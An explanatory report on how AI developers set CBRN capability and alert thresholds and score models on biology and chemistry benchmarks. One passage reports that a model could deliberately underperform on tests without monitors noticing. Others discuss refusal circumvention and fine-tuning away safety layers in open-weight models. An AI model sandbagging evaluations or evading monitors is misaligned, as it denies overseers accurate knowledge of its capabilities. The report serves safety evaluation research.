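# Capability thresholds that trigger human review of AI models with knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

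## What is a capability threshold, and what does crossing one set off?

In AI safety, a capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance, promising to apply stronger safeguards if an AI model gains it. The companies that publish these thresholds build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and set separate thresholds for different dangers. One group of dangers is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A typical CBRN threshold is that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon.

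No developer can test for that ability directly, because doing so would mean having a novice make a weapon. The developer instead starts with screening tests, which are automated sets of questions and tasks, and compares the results with an alert threshold, a score it set beforehand. A score above the alert threshold starts a human review, in which specialists examine the model more closely to determine whether it has crossed the capability threshold. If it has, and often if nobody can tell, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release.

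### The capability threshold is a sentence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a representative threshold. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" refers to how much better novices would do with the model than with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This improvement is called uplift.

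Uplift is difficult to measure because it depends on both the person and the model. A model can have extensive knowledge of virology and still add little for a user who has never worked in a laboratory. It may also add more than its exam scores suggest if it is good at diagnosing failed experiments from photographs.

By May 2025, six large developers had published thresholds of this kind. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they belong to, compares these thresholds and finds slight variations on one idea: a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with little scientific expertise significantly more help towards a biological weapon than they could get elsewhere.

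| Developer | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not subject-matter experts | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event, with help on dual-use scientific protocols | None stated |
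| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor (high level) or a low-skilled one (critical level) | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | None stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |

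These wordings date from May 2025, and Google has since changed its own. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the critical level for CBRN at uplift to actors with low to medium resources, in a set of reference scenarios, that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline for comparison is now a world without generative AI.

Nearly all of these sentences use an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift that is. The choice of baseline matters almost as much. If a developer compares each new model with the tools available that year, including last year's models, each increase in uplift can look small while the total keeps growing. Comparing every model with the tools of one fixed year avoids this problem, but over time that baseline becomes less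 like what attackers can actually use.

Several developers set thresholds at more than one level. OpenAI has a Critical level above High, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole production cycle with laboratory equipment and no human involved. In April 2026, Google added a "tracked" level below its critical one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post updated when the level was added, describes it as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

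OpenAI also does not treat the four CBRN risks equally. It prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for chemical capabilities. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks into a research category, outside the group it tests before each covered release. It reasoned that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that building a weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

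### The alert threshold is a number

OpenAI calls an alert threshold an "indicative threshold". It is a level of performance on an automated test, chosen in advance, that indicates a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. The term "alert threshold" comes from Google DeepMind, whose February 2025 framework applies it to a set of "early warning evaluations". The 2026 edition allows the alert threshold to draw on expert assessments as well as test results.

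One common reference point for the number is an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same questions. For example, if professional brewers correctly answer 60 percent of a set of questions about why a batch of beer went sour, a model that scores 20 percent is unlikely to give a novice a brewer's skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) applies similar reasoning to weapons. If a novice working with a model still performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, that is evidence that a bottleneck remains. Enough evidence of this sort supports a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the capability threshold. The inference rests on the assumption, which the Frontier Model Forum states explicitly, that people well short of expert skill do not pose an unacceptable risk.

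A model that scores 75 percent on the brewing questions is harder to judge, because outscoring brewers on a quiz, brewing, and teaching a beginner to brew are different abilities. For the same reason, a test score alone can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The score can overstate or understate what the model can do.

A high score can overstate the danger, because tests pose isolated tasks and leave out things that stop real attackers, such as restricted materials and the need for a specialised facility. A low score can understate the danger if the testers picked the wrong bottleneck and a model that fails at one step still helps with another. An attacker might also combine two models that each fail alone, or someone may find a better way of prompting the model a few months after release. To reduce this last risk, testers try to get a model's best performance, for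 example by using a version that does not refuse, which is called elicitation. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do outside testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that testing should establish how dangerous a model could be at most, which a lower bound does not do. It proposes adding a safety buffer to the measured score, equal to a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would have yielded.

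Google DeepMind builds in a buffer by designing its tests to trigger some time before a capability becomes critical, as Mary Phuong, a researcher there, explained in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*. She said the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where the company would think radical action justified, and that tests at that level still needed work. Even a perfect score on these early-warning tests would not show that a model had reached the critical level.

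### Two ways for an alarm to be wrong

The temperature alarm on a restaurant's walk-in freezer works the same way. The owner cares whether the food is still safe to serve, but the alarm responds to the air temperature at one sensor and rings at, say, minus 12 degrees. If someone props the door open during a long delivery, the air warms and sets off a false alarm, although the food is still frozen solid. A miss occurs if a fan fails at the far end and a shelf of fish thaws, but the alarm stays silent because its sensor hangs beside the cooling coil and stays cold.

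If the owner set the alarm to ring at minus 16 instead, it would catch some problems sooner but also ring at more deliveries. If the far end warms up and the sensor doesn't, the alarm won't ring at any setting, so the owner needs a second sensor to protect the fish there. When the alarm does ring, the owner should go in and look before throwing anything away.

A false alarm is an alert for a model that lacks the dangerous capability. It uses up specialists' time and can delay a release. A miss is the absence of an alert for a model that has the capability, so the model may reach the public without the safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum considers a miss the worse error and says that developers may therefore send more models for further assessment than need it.

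### From a score to safeguards

A score is still useful, mostly for practical reasons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep pace. Automated tests can do so, but expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model, takes far longer, as do studies that compare people working with and without a model. Few people are qualified to do this work for weapons, so a developer can use a screening test to decide where to spend the experts' time.

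Letting the test score alone decide is risky, even though it would take less work, because the harm in question is both rare and severe. OpenAI's framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Developers have very few real attacks against which to check a weapons test, and waiting for a missed danger to expose the test's flaws could mean harm on that scale. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers base the decision on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to give a clear answer. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

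OpenAI's 2025 framework sets out the steps in some detail, though Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. Every covered model goes through the automated tests before release. An internal advisory group receives the results whether or not they reach the indicative thresholds, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. If the scores stayed below those thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also determine that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for "deep dives", which range from expert consultation to laboratory studies.

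Google's procedure after an alert is to assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and to draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold.

The determination need not be a firm yes or no. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. That case concerned hacking, but the same wording is used for biology. A developer makes a precautionary determination when it treats a model as over a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

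Developers can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but they must meet extra requirements first. At OpenAI's High level, the company must protect the model against theft and must have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, blocking attempts to get around the refusals, and limiting access to trusted users. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

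OpenAI decides how far these commitments bind it. Its leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, and the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, under stated conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework's text supports that claim on at least these two points, but the claim doesn't cover how OpenAI behaves in practice.

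The human review that an alert threshold starts is an examination of the model, normally before the public can use it, to decide on safeguards. The AI industry also uses "human review" to mean checking users' conduct after release. A developer's software may flag a conversation as suspicious, and an employee may read it and close the user's account. This monitoring can be one of the safeguards, and Google also uses what it learns from monitoring in later assessments of its models.

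### Where the frameworks came from

The documents that contain these thresholds go by various names, most commonly "frontier safety framework". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, went into trial use that September.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI (2023) credited the earlier scaling policies and graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, though it called these levels speculative. For CBRN, medium meant that a model gave better help to people who were already experts. A model was graded high if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat. OpenAI would release a model only if its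 risk with safeguards in place was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or below.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* welcomed the framework, but added a day later that, although the structure seemed good, the high and critical levels might be set so high that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category. A threshold defined in words can therefore be set too high, just as a numerical one can, and better tests would not fix that.

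Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework on 17 May 2024. It set out "critical capability levels" and early warning tests, which were to run often enough to give notice before a model reached one of those levels. A few days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish similar frameworks, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. By April 2025, when OpenAI issued the second version of its framework, METR counted twelve developers with a published policy.

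## What are models asked, and how is their accuracy measured?

Developers screen models for CBRN knowledge with fairly few question sets, most about biology. Some are four-option quizzes, while others ask the model to explain in writing why an experiment failed. Nearly all are proxies, meaning they test knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Scores depend on the question format, the marking and how the tester runs the model, so 60 percent on one set can be a weaker result than 40 percent on another.

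### Testing dangerous knowledge without publishing it

Publishing a complete test of weapons knowledge with its answers would give readers part of a weapons manual. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants first described the steps an attacker would have to take. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, much as someone might test safe-cracking ability by asking how ordinary locks work.

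At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether the question was too sensitive to publish. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop, and the team took legal advice on whether publishing them would break US export controls.

The paper counts 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, reports that the set researchers now use has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Scores from different years may therefore be based on slightly different questions.

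To test whether the public questions are a fair proxy for 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive, Li and colleagues gave both sets to two open models, before and after removing hazardous knowledge from the models. Each time, the models scored about the same on both sets. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones, but it comes from two fairly small models. Both sets are also quizzes, so the result can't show that quiz knowledge carries over to a laboratory. Li and colleagues trust low scores more than high ones, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

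### Asking why an experiment failed

A novice who has all the facts can still fail in the laboratory, so many of the other question sets test troubleshooting. One of the most widely used is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. For each question, FutureHouse introduced a serious error into a published protocol (the written instructions for an experiment). The model is given a description of the bad result and has to identify how to fix the procedure.

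The original version is multiple-choice. For the tests in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, which are harder and closer to real use, because a scientist with a failed experiment has no list of options to choose from. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that LABBench2, the 2026 revision of LAB-Bench, also switched to open answers, in more realistic settings.

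BioLP-Bench, also from 2024, tests whether a model can find one fatal mistake inserted into a protocol along with harmless changes. It covers 11 common laboratory techniques. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a programming model, reports scores of 12.5 to 25.0 percent for four models.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench (2025) uses error scenarios written by experts. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), from the laboratory-software company Benchling, takes its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during their experiments. All these benchmarks cover ordinary biology. Using them as a danger signal assumes that a model that can fix a routine experiment could also help fix a dangerous one.

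SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, writes questions that relate more directly to weapons risk. Its best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores, uses VCT because the major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it the closest thing to a common test.

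Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first model with downloadable weights, describes three more SecureBio sets:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge. It measures the general foundation on which more specialised help would have to build.
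- World-Class Biology has 96 open questions, which call for expertise that few scientists have.

OpenAI also keeps some question sets private. It wrote its long-form biological questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. These questions cover sensitive information across five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A second, multiple-choice set from the same partnership tests tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Some of the answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure. This second set is unpublished, so a model can't have memorised it and can't find it online.

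### What a percentage means

On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing will still pick the right letter a quarter of the time. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score will then be *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), and solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60 percent becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47 percent known. The correction makes the most difference at low scores. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from a small model called Zephyr-7B, its score on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent. The corrected score fell from 54 to about 6 percent, a much larger loss than the raw scores suggest, since by those the model seems to have kept nearly half of its knowledge.

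The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random from all four options. A model that can rule out two of the options will guess correctly half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as knowledge.

VCT, HPCT and MBCT avoid most of this problem by asking the model to select every statement that applies. Each VCT question, for example, has between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and none of the others. A question with six statements has 2⁶ = 64 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 1.6 percent of the time. The chance is 1 in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten.

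The same rule gives low scores to people and models that nearly know the answer. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time will get all six right only about 53 percent of the time, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. On the 107 VCT questions that need no image, Reflection AI gives an expert score of 21.1 percent and a best model score of 56.4 percent. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, those scores would correspond to experts judging about 77 percent of individual statements correctly and the model about 91 percent. This calculation is rough, but it shows that virologists can score 21 percent while judging most individual statements correctly.

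For the WMDP chemistry questions, Reflection AI's software compared the probabilities that a model would write A, B, C or D next, and took the most likely letter as its answer. The model doesn't write anything, so it can't lower its score by refusing. It also can't reason before it answers, so the scores probably understate what today's reasoning models could do with the same questions.

Small faults in the software can change scores too. The standard instructions for the select-all tests use a dollar sign to mark where the chosen letters should go. Some models copied the dollar sign into their replies, and the software treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking. Without that fix, a model could have looked less capable than it was.

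### Marking open answers

Developers usually have another AI model mark written answers, because software can't mark them like multiple-choice answers and there are too few experts to read thousands of replies. For its long-form questions, OpenAI wrote detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific and used its o1-preview model as the grader. OpenAI compared the grader's marks with a biosecurity expert's, then adjusted the rubrics and the grader in response to the expert's comments.

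Reflection AI used a jury of three models to grade answers to World-Class Biology by majority vote. Each juror received a reference explanation and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors to look for. A jury depends less on any one grader's biases, but all three jurors also took the test, and the top scorer, Kimi K3, comes from the same family as one of them. If the jurors gave higher marks to answers that resembled their own, this could have affected the ranking. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Kimi K3's 47.9 percent and 14 percent, a score that SecureBio places above that of the average PhD-level biologist.

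### Getting a model's best performance

An attacker may work on a model for months, while a tester has perhaps a few weeks. Elicitation is meant to make up for this difference, and it usually starts by dealing with refusals. A refusal is scored as a wrong answer, even if the model could have answered correctly, and an attacker may later find a way around it. OpenAI therefore trains a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse.

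If testers have no version of the model that doesn't refuse, they can leave the refused questions out of the calculation. On World-Class Biology, Reflection AI's Beam model refused 4.9 percent of the time, and leaving out those replies raised its score from 37.9 to 39.8 percent. This is still a weak substitute for testing a version that doesn't refuse, because different models refuse different questions and so each is scored on a slightly different test.

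The tester then lets the model reason as much as possible before answering. Reflection AI set every model to its highest reasoning level and allowed up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) per reply. A reply that reached this limit before giving an answer got no credit.

SecureBio saw how much the setting can affect scores when it tested ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can browse and run code. Partway through the testing, the product apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the selected HPCT and MBCT questions fell below those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the newer system knew less biology.

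Giving a model tools such as a web browser brings the test closer to real use, and OpenAI found that browsing helped somewhat on its tacit-knowledge questions. But the model may also score well by finding the answer key or a discussion of the question online, which testers call contamination. OpenAI initially reported that o3 with browsing scored 43 percent on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42 percent. After the company did more to remove contamination, o3's score fell below the expert median.

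Repeated attempts can also raise a score, depending on how the tester counts them. Reflection AI gave each model three attempts at ten DNA-design tasks, which the jury marked on a scale from zero to one. Beam averaged 27.9 percent across all attempts, but scored 51.6 percent when only its best attempt at each task counted. The higher figure applies if the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, for instance by checking it with a program. A novice with three conflicting explanations of a failed experiment may be unable to choose between them, in which case the average is the better guide.

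A developer that plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also has reason to test the model after fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that anyone with the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. Removing the hazardous knowledge beforehand may not solve this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their removal method doesn't stop users from teaching that knowledge back to an open model.

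These choices explain why OpenAI calls the result of any single round of elicitation a lower bound. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester chose a poor prompt or stopped too early. OpenAI lists several things that might bring out more ability, including further fine-tuning, longer runs and different "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work.

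Contamination and lucky guesses can push a score above the model's real ability, as the ProtocolQA result shows, so a score is not always a lower bound. A model might also fail on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade the monitors at the time, so this is evidence that Astra can hide its ability under pressure, but not that it did so in its biological tests.

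### How the scores compare with those of experts

The first five rows of the table come from Reflection AI, which compared 13 models with downloadable weights in 2026. The last three are results that OpenAI published for its own models in July 2025.

| Question set | Questions | Comparison score | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 408, four options | 25% (chance) | Best 78.2% |
| VCT, text only | 107, select all that apply | 21.1% (experts) | Best 56.4% |
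| HPCT | 100, select all that apply | 31% (above the median expert) | Best 61% |
| MBCT | 200, select all that apply | 33% (above the median expert) | Best 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96, open answers | 14% (above the mean expert) | Best 47.9% |
| OpenAI's virology troubleshooting | 350, multiple-choice | 40% (average human) | All above 40% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 108, open answers | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | All below 42% |
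| OpenAI's tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% |

On all four SecureBio sets, the best open models now score well above the experts. If anything, the comparison favours the experts on HPCT and MBCT, because they answered only questions matched to their own specialities, while the models answered everything. The gaps between the leading models are less meaningful. On a set of only 107 questions, a score near 50 percent could be off by about nine points in either direction because of which questions are included. GLM-5.2's 35-point lead over the experts on VCT is too large to be luck, but its 4.4-point lead over Beam could easily be.

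Reflection AI left out closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, so the table also doesn't show the scores of the strongest models in the world. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, at 48 percent on VCT. That figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the full test includes questions with images.

The last two rows show that "expert level" can mean different things. On the tacit-knowledge questions, every model OpenAI tested beat the expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus. A developer could cite this result to claim either that its models had passed the experts or that they hadn't, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a model reaches an alert threshold.

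Whether one of these sets is saturated depends on what a developer needs it for. In the strict sense, a set is saturated when most new models score too high for it to distinguish between them. SecureBio's Fragment Design task, in which a model divides a DNA sequence into pieces for later assembly, is close to that point. Eleven of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts.

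HPCT is a less obvious case because its top score is only 61 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the five leading models are within one point of each other, and the lowest of the 13 models scored 48.3 percent, far above the 31 percent mark for experts. A developer can therefore no longer use the test to argue that a typical new model is below expert level. The same was true of OpenAI's virology questions by July 2025, when even the older GPT-4o scored above the human average.

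World-Class Biology leaves the most room for improvement of the four SecureBio sets, although the top models also score far above humans on it. In 2025, no model had reached the expert scores on ProtocolQA or the tacit-knowledge questions, but those results are more than a year old, and newer models may have passed the experts. On the WMDP biology questions, Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, already scored 76.3 percent in early 2024, or about 68 percent after correcting for guessing.

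### Few chemical questions and almost no nuclear ones

Public tests cover the four CBRN domains very unevenly. For chemistry, the main public set is the 408 questions in WMDP. In the original count of 412, almost a third were on general chemistry. Some steps an attacker would have to complete had very few questions, such as purification with 20 and analysis with 21, so one answer changes the score in either category by about five percentage points.

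On this set, Reflection AI's 13 models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent, which corresponds to knowing roughly 45 to 71 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. The company describes Beam's 62.4 percent as limited capability. Beam scored below the leading models, but Reflection AI had only chance and the other models to compare it with. Without an expert score, these figures don't show whether a trained chemist would do better or worse than Beam.

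OpenAI also uses its biology tests as the indicator for chemistry, so it doesn't need a large set of chemistry tests. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort if biological weapons could do more damage, but it assumes that a model won't improve much faster at chemistry than at biology.

WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions. Neither do the tests in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed 18 models in seven areas of risk. The laboratory tested the models on biological troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and could not rule out that most of them had entered its warning zone for these risks. The first version of STREAM, a standard for how developers should report their test results, covers only chemical and biological question sets, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark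 evaluations?* (2025).

Secrecy explains much of the nuclear gap. OpenAI gave the need for classified information as one reason for moving nuclear risks out of its regular testing. People who write test questions have to know the right answers, and many of those who know them for nuclear weapons design are bound by secrecy laws. A developer without access to classified information could write questions from published sources, but it couldn't judge answers that went beyond those sources, and the danger would begin with such answers. If someone with access did the marking, the results could also be sensitive, because marking an answer correct would confirm a secret.

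This explanation works less well for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Making one depends less on secret designs than on obtaining the material, and a set of questions is a poor test of whether a model could help someone obtain it.

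## How do developers decide which score is concerning?

Nobody has measured which score on a biology test corresponds to a real ability to help a novice make a weapon, so developers have to choose their alert thresholds by other means. They can match the threshold to human experts' scores, keep it well below the scores of earlier models, or leave a margin for progress before the next test. They can also limit how often the released system answers dangerous questions, or work backwards from the amount of harm they would accept.

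The choice of threshold can determine whether a score triggers an alert. In one set of 21 results from 2025, a threshold set at expert level triggered no alerts, while one set at the level of an older model would have triggered eight.

### Matching human experts

In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published the calculations behind its thresholds, which it calls "yellow lines". It proposed three for biology and chemistry. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The laboratory also has "red lines", at which a developer should suspend development or deployment, but it proposed no numbers for these in biology or chemistry.

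The yellow line for troubleshooting experiments is 41.3 percent. This is easy to misread, because it is an error rate. The laboratory started from expert scores on two of the question sets described earlier. On BioLP-Bench, experts find 38.4 percent of the planted mistakes and so miss 61.6 percent. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, they answer 79.0 percent of the questions correctly and get 21.0 percent wrong. The line is the average of the two error rates:

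(61.6 + 21.0) / 2 = 41.3 percent

A model crosses the line when its own average error rate falls below 41.3 percent, meaning that it makes fewer mistakes than the experts. The laboratory tested 18 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 21 sets of results. None of them crossed. These five came closest:

| | BioLP-Bench, correct | ProtocolQA, correct | Average error |
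|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% | 41.3% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.6% | 63.9% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0% | 69.4% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 30.3% | 73.2% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 51.1% |

Two models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, beat the experts on BioLP-Bench. They stayed on the safe side of the threshold only because they did worse than the experts on ProtocolQA and the laboratory averaged the two scores. Both would have triggered an alert if the laboratory had raised one whenever a model beat the experts on either test. Averaging each model's scores also assumes that an attacker uses only one model. Someone who used o4-mini's answers on BioLP-Bench and DeepSeek-R1's on ProtocolQA would have an average error of 39.0 percent, which is low enough to cross the threshold.

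The laboratory got this result with little effort to elicit the models' capabilities, and it thought that with more effort the models might already have crossed the threshold. This is one reason it could not rule out that most models were in its warning zone.

The argument for using expert scores is that they have some connection to the danger. In the laboratory's analysis, a lack of practical skill often hinders attackers at the stage of building a biological weapon. A model that troubleshoots as well as a specialist could partly make up for an unskilled group's lack of one. Expert scores also don't change when a competitor releases a better model.

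But the meaning of "expert" varies between tests. For BioLP-Bench, it meant someone with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience. For the WMDP questions, the laboratory used baselines of 60.5 percent in biology and 43.3 percent in chemistry. Each baseline came from two specialists working for up to a week without outside resources, which is too few people to show how specialists in general would score. The format also matters, since the median expert scored only 42 percent on OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA.

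An expert baseline also stops being useful once every model beats it. All the models in the laboratory's study scored above both WMDP baselines, including Qwen-2.5-7b, a small model that anyone can download. So did all 13 open models that Reflection AI later tested on the chemistry questions. An alert threshold at these levels would send every model to the reviewers and would not help them decide which to examine first.

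The laboratory's other two yellow lines use the WMDP baselines, but combine them with refusals. For biology, it averages four numbers: a model's error rate on WMDP, its error rate in predicting whether proteins are toxic, and how often it refuses the harmful requests in each of two collections. To get the line, the laboratory put in the WMDP experts' error rate of 39.5 percent. It had no expert score for toxicity prediction, so it assumed 80 percent accuracy, and it required a refusal rate of 80 percent on both collections:

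(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 ≈ 55 percent

The chemistry line, 51.3 percent, comes from a similar calculation with five numbers. As before, a lower result is more worrying.

It's hard to say what this kind of average measures. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would get (0 + 0 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 50 percent, and so would a model that got every knowledge question wrong and refused nothing. Both would cross the threshold, although they pose very different dangers.

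Only two of the models the laboratory tested, Llama-3.1-8b (63.6 percent) and Claude 4 Sonnet (56.5 percent), fall on the safe side of the biology line. Both scored far above the WMDP experts and passed mainly because they refused so often. Llama-3.1-8b has downloadable weights, so a user could train away the refusals and keep the knowledge.

Shanghai AI Lab offers all three lines only as a preliminary reference and wants developers to study how attacks might really happen before they set firmer ones. Its February 2026 update covered five other risks, such as hacking and self-replication, and added newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to some of the tests. The update has no chapter on biology or chemistry, so it doesn't develop the lines further or show whether the newer models have crossed the 41.3 percent line.

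### Staying well below earlier models

A developer whose models lag behind the leaders can use a simpler rule. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that such a company can adapt as its own policy. It includes "pre-hazard thresholds", which are scores a model must stay below on cheap automated tests. METR left the numbers blank and instructs the developer to set them significantly below the scores of both human experts and a few reference models.

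For CBRN weapons, the suggested tests are again ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. METR lists these scores for comparison:

| | ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79% | 38.4% |
| OpenAI's o1 models | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 33% (o1) |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 20% |

A model must score below the threshold on every test, so a low score on one can't offset a high score on another. It must also score below a separate limit for general ability, based on the best models of early 2024, and the developer must not have specially trained it on biological or chemical data. If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must begin a much more thorough evaluation and adopt any safeguards the results show are necessary.

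This rule is far stricter than Shanghai AI Lab's. If a developer filled in the blanks with GPT-4o's scores, 57.4 and 20 percent, eight of the lab's 21 sets of results would exceed at least one threshold, including one from Qwen-3-32b, a mid-sized open model. METR wants the thresholds set below the reference models' scores, so a developer that followed its advice would probably flag more than eight.

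The comparison is rough because testers run the same questions differently. GPT-4o scored 20 percent on BioLP-Bench in METR's list but 14.9 percent in the laboratory's tests. For the ProtocolQA figures for GPT-4o and o1-preview in METR's list, testers asked each question 32 times and took the most common answer, while the laboratory asked each question only once. A developer that copies a reference score but not the testing method may set its threshold several points too high or too low.

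The main advantage of this rule is that a small company can apply it without knowing much about weapons, because it can rely on evaluations that others have already done. If a stronger model was thoroughly evaluated and lacked the dangerous capability, a weaker one probably lacks it too. The condition about training data covers the exception, a model that is weak in general but unusually good at biology.

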